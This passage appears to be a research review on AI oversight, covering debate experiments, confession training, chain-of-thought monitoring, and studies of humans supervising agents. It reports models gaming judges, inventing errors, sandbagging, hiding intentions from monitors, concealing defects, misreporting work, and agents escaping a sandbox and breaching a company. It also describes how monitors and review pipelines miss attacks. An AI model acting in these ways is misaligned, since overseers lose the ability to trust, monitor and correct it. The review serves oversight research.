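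Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Both conditions failed together in those pairs, and there were only five pairs in total, so the experiment can't show how much each condition matters.

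The critic's first statement provided almost all the benefit, and further rounds changed few verdicts. An overseer could therefore save money by asking for one critique. In the three successful pairs, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's own, so a developer could have got nearly the same labels by trusting the critic outright. The judge's checking would matter more with a dishonest critic, but the experiment didn't include one that had learned to win by misleading the judge. It also didn't use the labels to train a model.

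### Training against a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested debate in training. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts replace human ratings. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on hard mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They kept the correct answers out of training and used them only to measure when the model was exploiting the judge's mistakes.

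In the ordinary version, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the model also learned to play a critic that attacked the solution in a short statement. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six of the eight votes favoured it, for example, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to add comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver reached its best accuracy more slowly but stayed near it.

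| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers. The gain in peak accuracy is small. The stability matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so can't stop training at the right moment.

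The critic learned to exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, it wrote long critiques and won almost every debate. The researchers think debate training will probably lead to this unless developers restrict the players. In this experiment, limits of up to 150 words prevented it, but a short limit leaves less room to explain a subtle error.

When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response, the critic began to invent quotations and errors. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, and accuracy nearly matched that of the standard judge with a single critique. Extra turns may be useful in training even though they did not improve the labels in Elasky and colleagues' experiment.

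Instructions had little lasting effect. The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but by late training it rarely did, because conceding lowered its reward. A solver instructed to give wrong answers also learned to ignore the instruction, because it could win more easily with correct ones. This is encouraging, but the test was mild, because an instruction in a prompt may be much easier to train away than an aim the model has already learned.

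In a separate test, the researchers rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic improved slowly, although the same model learned to classify solutions accurately when it acted as the judge, so the critic's ability was not the main obstacle. A weak judge may limit debate even when the critic knows the answer.

A concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues had a less favourable result. The solver became more accurate on an easier set of mathematics problems, but the critic increasingly won with false criticisms. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the starting model already did so well on those problems that Wells and colleagues had to weaken it by restricting its reasoning.

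### Human judges and confirmation bias

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with human judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, including mirror life and supersonic aircraft. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general subject, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each participant chose between two specific statements, read a debate with three short turns on each side, and then chose again.

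Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028). With a single consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be due to chance. This is evidence that debate can correct false beliefs, but people were still wrong more than 40% of the time after a debate. The two groups' final scores differed by about nine points, a gap that chance alone could produce with roughly 100 people in each condition.

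Participants' confidence gave some indication of when to trust their judgements. Across the debate and group discussion experiments, 61.3% of judgements were right after the debate. Among those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were right, but only 27.6% of judgements were that confident. An overseer who could tolerate an error rate of one in four could accept these and spend more time on the rest. When several people's judgements were combined in a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate as a group did not improve accuracy.

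Model judges gained less from the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although this could be chance (p = 0.068). Several of the model judges started above 84%, so they had little room to improve.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who know which answer an AI system prefers. In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants scored about 55% on their own and 71% after talking to the system. The system alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. Half the participants first read the system's arguments for both answers. This made no significant difference overall, but those participants were more accurate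 on questions that the system got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it is weaker evidence.

The second experiment gave people more time. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions, saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. They knew the system was usually right but not always. After the research, they were more confident in its answers on average, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. A reviewer who confirms several true details in a wrong answer may trust the whole answer more.

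Half the freelancers also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. They scored 73%, compared with 74% for the others, and the planned main tests found no significant difference. In the first of two groups recruited, people with the list scored 72% and the others 74% (p = 0.027). The difference disappeared in the second group, which earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. A planned secondary analysis of both groups together also found slightly less improvement among people with the list. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so the list may have taken time away from more useful research.

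Ten other people did the research without AI help and scored 73% on average. Two of them outscored all 106 people who had seen the system's answers, and two did very badly. The group is too small to show that people do better without AI, but its results suggest that the AI's answers added little for people with time to do their own research.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues with more hopeful results, in which people using a model did better than people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy improves on the model alone only while people know things the model doesn't.

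### Wider gaps between judge and system

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how oversight changes as the overseen system becomes more capable. They treat it as a game between an overseer and a system trying to defeat it, and give each an Elo rating, as in chess. If the overseer's rating is G and the system's is H, the overseer wins with probability

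1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give a 50% chance of winning, and a 400-point disadvantage gives about 9%. Each model has separate ratings as overseer and as the overseer's opponent. The researchers compared these with a general rating from Chatbot Arena to see how much general ability helps in each role. In debate, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are its opponents. On one set of factual questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge.

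They then considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the overseer's role is easier, giving it a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, and each point of general ability adds one point in either role. Overseeing a system 400 points stronger in one step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time, so both succeed about 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, the overall chance falls to about 52%.

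| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success of nested oversight at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

Even in debate, oversight is estimated to fail almost half the time, and the estimated success rates fall further for stronger systems. These estimates also depend on the games used. In Wargames, another language model decides whether the AI system has escaped, and describing an escape is very different from carrying one out. In Backdoor Code, more capable models did better mainly because they wrote backdoors that worked, not because they hid them better.

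Recchia and colleagues question the favourable result for debate. The questions stayed equally hard while the judges improved, so better judges may simply have known more of the answers. A real overseer faces harder questions as the systems improve. Testing debate under those conditions would require keeping the judge the same while the debaters improve and the questions get harder.

### Why the results differ

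Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the judge lacks. In the experiments with hidden texts, the judge lacked information, and a debater could supply it by quoting the decisive sentence. Khan and colleagues found that debate's advantage weakened when the judge could read the text. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the judge had all the information but lacked the skill to use it, so a critic helped only by pointing to something the judge could verify. Results from hidden texts are therefore weak evidence of whether a reviewer who can see every line of a program will find its faults.

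How much a critique helps the judge also depends on how easy the disputed point is to check. If a critic gives an input that makes a program fail, the judge can work through that input. But a critic of a research plan may only be able to say that an assumption looks doubtful, and the judge then has to decide whose doubts are reasonable. Most of the positive results with model judges come from mathematics, code and logic puzzles, where the researchers also had correct answers to score against. Debate is most needed on questions without known answers, where its effect is also hardest to measure.

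A critic must be more capable than the judge to add anything, but if it is far more capable, it may make points that the judge can't follow. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two systems resolve their disagreement step by step and present the result to the judge. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the two systems, the weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with this procedure than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. Cooperation may be easier for a weak judge to follow, but it lacks the protection of an opponent with a reason to expose mistakes.

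Debate also loses that protection if the two systems work together against the judge, which Engels and colleagues leave out of their games. Copies of one model may share blind spots even if they don't cooperate. The most capable debaters in these experiments were Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their judges were models from the same two families. A person judging a much stronger system would face a wider gap in ability and less familiar mistakes.

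## Tests of self-reports and of monitors that read a model's reasoning

An overseer can also get evidence from the system that did the work, either by asking it what went wrong or by having a monitor read its chain of thought. Both methods take fewer resources than a debate or a full human review, because the system already has much of the relevant information. But the overseer is checking that same system, so the value of the evidence depends on what the system's training rewarded.

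### Rewarding an honest confession

When a coding agent rewrites a failing test and reports success, the false report helps it earn its reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training that rewards a model separately for reporting honestly. After the model answers, a second message prompts it to write a confession that lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer.

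*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hard programming task where an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, so training favours the trick. A false confession might also fool its judge half the time. But a model that used a trick can confess and show how it did so, which is easy to verify. If the judge accepts honest confessions 90% of the time, confessing has an expected reward of 0.9, compared with 0.5 for lying.

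This result depends on the separation. If an admission also made the model lose its reward for the answer, lying would earn 1.0 on average (0.5 from the trick and 0.5 from the false confession), while confessing would still earn only 0.9.

Barak and colleagues compare the arrangement to a tip line where an offender can turn himself in, collect a reward and keep what he gained from the offence. Confession training therefore doesn't deter bad answers, but it doesn't encourage them either, because the reward for confessing isn't used to train the answers. If a developer later used confessions to penalise answers in training, the model would again have an incentive to lie when confessing.

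OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks meant to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all answers, so the model failed to confess to more than 4.4% of its faults. If it broke its instructions in 20% of its answers, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those.

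Confession training can work even with a weak judge. In one experiment, the model had to alternate between sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words. The judge counted badly, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of these failures in the answers. The same judge also graded the confessions, yet they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures. But a wrong word count is easy to admit and confirm, and honesty may have less of an advantage when a fault takes expertise to explain.

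Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer training run. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model more often admitted failing an objective instead of saying it was unsure. Results on a sandbagging test seemed to get worse. The model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so deliberately, to avoid a high score that would have prevented its deployment.

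OpenAI describes confession training as a small-scale proof of concept. Because the training changes the same model that does the ordinary work, it could in theory make the model worse at that work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this risk by training honest reporting into a separate add-on, which the developer switches off while the model does its main task.

### Faults that a system does not report

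Developers increasingly review little of the code that agents write, so they rely mainly on the agent's report to learn what changed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) warns that current training may reward correct code and claims of completion more than faithful reporting.

Even so, in some tests agents without confession training rarely hid a failure. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compared 14 coding agents on tasks with a shortcut that looked like a finished job. In 12 runs, most agents never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, and two did so twice. The agents differed more when a user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Two always went along without mentioning the contradiction, and four never did.

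In *Truthgate* (2026), a small model attempted impossible programming tasks 36 times and never hid a failure. With so few runs, its true rate of hiding failures could be as high as about 8%. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) looked at agents that cheated. Nearly all had noted in their reasoning that cheating conflicted with their instructions, but how much they told the user varied widely by model.

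A system can't report a fault it hasn't noticed. According to OpenAI, almost all the missing confessions came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model didn't realise it had made. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents add features to a program in stages, suggests that such mistakes are common. When an agent finished a stage with its own tests passing, its code passed the hidden tests only 52.7% of the time. If the previous stage had failed, the figure was 24.5%, because agents rarely noticed their earlier errors and kept building on them.

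If the coding agent in the earlier example noticed 12 of its 20 daily faults, even a perfectly honest report would leave eight for the reviewers to find. A monitor reading the agent's reasoning would probably miss many of those eight, because the reasoning would contain no sign of them.

A confession also depends on the question. Barak and colleagues note that a model may honestly report the faults it is asked about but leave out those nobody thought to ask about. Questions can also produce false confessions. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), researchers tried to get confessions from models trained to imitate other models that had hidden quirks. One comparison model had been trained to imitate a model without such a quirk, yet it confessed to specific harmful goals, and its confessions largely followed the wording of the question. An overseer therefore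 needs to check a confession against other evidence before acting on it.

### What a monitor learns from the reasoning

A chain of thought is monitorable if a monitor can use it to tell what the model is doing, especially whether it is misbehaving. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why this might work. If a harmful action takes more reasoning than the model can do without writing it down, some of the plan has to appear in the text. The text only has to include enough of the model's reasoning for the monitor to recognise the problem.

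*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions for monitoring a model's written reasoning. The model must need written reasoning for complex tasks, the text must be readable, and it must reflect the computation behind the answer. The monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and do so better than it could from the model's actions alone.

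OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations of three types. Some make one change, such as adding a hint to a question, and test whether the monitor can tell that the hint influenced the answer. Others use problems with few possible solutions and test whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took. The rest test whether the monitor can predict something that researchers can measure separately, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

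OpenAI's summary score, g-mean², multiplies the share of cases the monitor flags among those with the property by the share it clears among those without it. If these shares are 80% and 90%, the score is 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears nothing.

A monitor can be right in most cases and still miss most deceptive runs. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) tested a monitor on a customer-support model trained to conceal product defects. The monitor was right 75.4% of the time overall but caught only 39.5% of the deceptive runs.

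In almost every setting OpenAI studied in 2025, monitors did substantially better with the chain of thought than with actions and answers alone. Longer reasoning generally made models easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned at length could nearly match the performance of a larger model that reasoned briefly, and the smaller model was easier to monitor, but it needed more computing power. There were exceptions, including a sycophancy test in which models were very hard to monitor.

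A model's reasoning is most useful to a monitor when the same action could have an innocent or a harmful explanation. A low test score, for example, could reflect either sandbagging or a lack of ability, whereas deleting a company's records looks harmful whatever the model was thinking. An agent's report can also clear up this ambiguity. In nine of the *Truthgate* runs, a check based only on actions counted the agent as falsely claiming success, but in all nine the agent's report said that it had edited the contradictory test.

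METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes tests in which an agent pursued a second task alongside its assigned one while a monitor model tried to detect this. The monitor's success depended on how capable the agent was relative to the monitor.

OpenAI also tried asking models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint. This helped monitors, but the reasoning models wrote before replying revealed more than the replies did. Barak and colleagues found that monitors often did worse with a confession than with the chain of thought, though confessions helped in some tests. Many of these tests were about what had influenced an answer, while the confession training had focused on whether models broke instructions.

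### Training against the monitor

Penalising a model in training whenever a monitor flags its reasoning can teach it to hide its cheating rather than stop. Suppose cheating earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt earns 0.1 on average, and each flag subtracts 2. A model that writes about cheating in its reasoning and then cheats gets −1, which is worse than it would get by being honest, but a model that cheats without writing about it still gets 1. In 2025, OpenAI reported that models under strong supervision of this kind could learn to hide their intentions while continuing to misbehave. The monitor then raises fewer alarms, and the developer may think the problem has gone away.

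A model's reasoning can also become less useful to a monitor without a direct penalty. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), researchers trained models on programming, mathematics and formal proofs. For mathematics and proofs, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply even when the reward depended only on the task. Adding a reward for satisfying the monitor made the reasoning less informative in all three areas. A different reward, which favoured informative reasoning, kept the reasoning monitorable and prevented cheating.

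Training documents can have a similar effect. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reproduced an experiment in which a model first learned to conceal product defects and was then trained on documents describing a monitor for concealment. Afterwards, the model kept concealing defects, but the monitor caught much less of the concealment.

Some developers have accidentally scored chains of thought during training. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that this had happened with several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research mostly agreed with this analysis and noted that Anthropic had made similar mistakes. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*,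 Redwood warned that misleading reasoning could make deliberate misbehaviour look like an accident, and that later models trained on that reasoning could learn to write in the same way. Redwood added that Anthropic didn't rely heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring in its risk report.

Researchers had other reasons to expect a decline. *Monitoring Monitorability* lists penalties for long reasoning and the fact that larger models have less need to write out their steps. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives another reason, which is that new designs may reason in internal numbers instead of text.

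### The decline reported for GPT-6 Astra

Early evidence from large models was reassuring. In its 2025 study, OpenAI found no meaningful loss of monitorability over two large reinforcement learning runs. In March 2026, it published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, which argued that models' poor control over their written reasoning supported the use of monitors.

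Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability. Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, some empty or nearly empty, that left out evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, much of the difference from the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, disappeared. In two tests, the difference remained even when the chains were longer. For example, a patient's stated opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions, but its reasoning often gave a justification that appeared independent of that opinion.

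| What the monitor could read | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower score at most lengths |
| Actions and answers only | Higher score |
| Reasoning and actions | Lower score at most lengths |

The higher score for actions partly reflects real improvement, because Astra's answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. But in one test, Astra scored better only because it hid a forbidden action less skilfully.

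Astra can also do more without writing out its reasoning. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can complete this way may have become about ten times longer, measured by the time a person would need.

Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following an instruction about their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. Such control could help a model mislead a monitor, but the test doesn't show that Astra uses it that way in ordinary work. OpenAI was fairly confident that it hadn't put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought in training, and was still investigating the cause.

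OpenAI released Astra anyway, and in its *Safety overview* (2026) argued that the model was better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of this difference could arise because the monitor caught a smaller share of Astra's misbehaviour, but the share would have to be much smaller to explain all of it. If every flag was correct and the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour, it would have to catch only about 37% of Astra's for the true totals to be equal.

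OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. Better initial training on text and some design changes helped models solve problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over what they wrote. OpenAI says measuring these two abilities is an imperfect substitute for measuring monitorability directly. According to Inc. Russia, models with more control were no better at escaping monitors in some of the study's tests.

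Other developers have reported smaller changes. Davies and Bearman cite Google DeepMind's statement that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its past models, although its reasoning remains readable and informative. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 has slightly more control over its chain of thought than an earlier Mythos model. The companies use different tests, so their figures can't show whose models are easiest to monitor. Davies and Bearman recommend giving qualified outsiders access to the raw reasoning so they can check such claims.

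### From a flag to a human decision

A monitor's detection rate doesn't measure how often a person learns about a problem and acts on it. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 fellowship report from the research organisation GovAI, examines how AI companies monitor the agents they use for their own work. In offline monitoring, a monitor reads a transcript of what an agent did after the agent has finished. It flags suspicious transcripts for human reviewers, who decide what to do about them.

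Companies usually filter the flags before reviewers see them because serious misbehaviour is rare. Suppose agents produce 100,000 transcripts a day, ten of which show serious misbehaviour. A monitor that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise nine correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Its g-mean² is about 0.89, but fewer than one in 100 of its flags is correct. A second filter can remove most of the false alarms, but it may also discard some of the nine real cases.

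Anthropic and OpenAI test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are made-up transcripts of harmful behaviour. The table uses invented rates to show how 1,000 of them would move through a monitoring system.

| Stage | Invented rate | Attacks left |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor flags the transcript | 90% | 900 |
| Filters forward it to a reviewer | 60% of those flagged | 540 |
| The reviewer escalates it | 70% of those forwarded | 378 |

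A company could truthfully publish a detection rate of 90% even though its reviewers escalated only 38% of the attacks. A perfect monitor would raise the share escalated only to 42%, while a filter that forwarded 90% of flagged attacks would raise it to about 57%. If the company monitored only 80% of its agents' work, and attacks were equally likely in monitored and unmonitored work, reviewers would escalate about 30% of all attacks.

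GovAI found that Anthropic published how often its monitors flagged synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks reached human review. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. This would be weak evidence if employees noticed only obvious cases, because the monitor could still miss all the subtle ones.

GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of work they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach a reviewer, and the share of those that the reviewer escalates. Synthetic attacks, like errors planted to test human reviewers, give a useful estimate only if they resemble real ones.

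GovAI also asks companies to publish the delay between an attack and its detection. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports two such figures. OpenAI's monitors were not running during the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, and OpenAI later replayed the intrusion through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their restricted environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew about the attack, so the result is weaker evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar one. In a live incident in September, the system flagged a model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

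## Studies of people who supervise AI agents

An alert or an honest report helps only if the person receiving it reads it, understands it and acts on it. People who supervise AI agents often approve faulty work even when the evidence of the fault is on their screen. They do so for different reasons, which call for different remedies.

Automation complacency is the decline in checking after a system has worked well for a while. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention from answering too many requests for permission, however reliable the system is. A supervisor who does check may look for signs that the work is right, such as a passing test, instead of trying to make it fail. This confirmation-seeking resembles the bias that Recchia and colleagues found in people researching an AI system's answers.

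Rational inattention is a decision not to check because checking costs more than it is likely to save. Suppose 2% of a coding agent's changes are faulty, and a reviewer who earns $60 an hour needs 30 minutes to check one change. The check costs $30, so it is worthwhile only if a fault would cost more than $1,500. The reviewer may be sensible to approve a new button colour unread, but probably not a change to the payment system.

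According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it more freedom. It can be hard to tell from the outside whether they have learned which tasks are safe or become complacent. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI and heard accounts of both. Some deliberately skipped checks on unimportant work. Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped checking, including one who found that an article cited by the AI system didn't exist.

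### Reviewing a web agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with AI agents.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The display showed the agent's plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a live view of the browser. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve attempts to calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the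 youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none ended up with the right answer.

Some participants had the evidence they needed to catch the agent's errors but accepted them anyway. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart, although the browser showed only two. Another participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it. One participant accepted an error knowingly, after seeing that the agent had found only five of six recipes and deciding that five was probably enough.

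Participants found the full display long and repetitive, so the second study tested three shorter ones. Participants judged finished answers and could still open the full log.

| Display | What it showed | Wrong answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps in order | 39% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citation | A written explanation linked to screenshots | 52% | 4.9 minutes |
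| Specification | The task's requirements, ticked or unticked, and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 9.0 minutes |

Participants used each display on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference between displays. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it can show that the agent visited a sensible website but not that it misread the page.

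The third study compared the original display with a new one that added requirements and assumptions, each linked to the relevant screenshot and part of the log. Twelve new participants had about five minutes to judge each answer from an agent running on GPT-5. Half of the answers were wrong. When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the original. Overall accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference of two judgements out of 48.

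Both of those judgements concerned right answers, which participants sometimes rejected with the old display but never with the new one. Going by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' averages, participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, but their confidence in these mistaken acceptances rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new display.

With so few participants, the time saved could be due to chance, and the rise in confidence is only just large enough to rule chance out. Participants could also search the web and redo the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference in accuracy. They may have been more confident because the new display repeated the agent's own claims. The researchers prepared the display by hand from the agent's log, and if the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick.

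### Defects that pass the tests

Programmers can check an agent's work more directly by running the code. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, the code had a visible defect, which made the supplied tests fail and produced a comment explaining the problem. In the other two, the code had a silent defect, so it passed the tests but broke a less obvious requirement. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

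Participants easily identified the visible defects but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent ones (39%). In one task, the program had to subtract refunds from a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not expose it.

| Stage reached with a silent defect | Cases out of 71 |
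|---|---|
| Did something beyond running the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these stages. Of the 43 defects left unfixed, 34 remained because the participant never produced evidence that exposed them. In five cases the participant had the evidence but didn't see what it meant, and in four the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Almost everyone did some extra checking, but much of it was unlikely to find the defect.

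In 79% of the cases participants failed to fix, they still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they succeeded and 5.8 when they failed, although some of the extra time would have gone into the repair itself. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so practice in delegating doesn't seem to replace knowledge of the work.

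Several people interviewed earlier had said that a visible failure brought their attention back. In the experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one. When a correct task came in between, they fixed one of 11. This suggests that a single correct task can undo the effect of seeing a defect, but the second figure comes from only six people. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible one, so the improvement to 50% immediately afterwards was also modest. The share fixed varied far more between individual tasks, from 8% to 75%.

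### What an approval rate shows

Some agents ask for permission before they run a command, so that a person can stop a dangerous one. Two Anthropic articles report how often users accept these requests. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a figure of 93%, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. The second article also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

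An approval rate alone can't show whether users are paying attention. Suppose they see 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and reject 30. The 30 may include all ten dangerous ones or none of them, and the approval rate is 97% either way. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that users look at them more closely, but users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

The rate also leaves out commands that users never see. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off, and almost half of active command-line users have written rules that approve certain commands automatically. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". Since a Python program can do almost anything on a computer, such a rule removes most of the protection that permission requests provide.

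Researchers can measure supervisors' attention only if they know which requests are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected the command, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

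The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been those who clicked quickly. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because the testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands even near the start. OpenAI gives lack of expertise as another reason users approve commands without understanding the consequences.

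The testers worked in a practice environment where a destroyed file would not have mattered to them, so people working on their own projects may be more careful. Anthropic also published the figures to support making the classifier the default. Even so, the planted command is much better evidence about attention than the 97% approval rate.

### From watching steps to reading a summary

A permission request reaches the user before the agent acts, but as agents work for longer on their own, users increasingly check only the result. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, call the consequence the reduced-supervision paradox. An agent is useful because users don't have to watch it, but the less they watch, the more they depend on the records and controls in the software around it.

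Studies of people who supervise AI agents describe two risks. One is compression, where a short result stands in for many steps and hides the decisive one. The other is substitution, where the system that did the work also writes the explanation and runs the checks meant to justify it. Suppose a coding agent takes 60 steps to speed up a database and deletes old customer records at step 41. A reviewer watching that step would probably stop it. A reviewer who reads afterwards that the agent "removed redundant data" sees a successful repair, and if they ask for details, the same agent answers.

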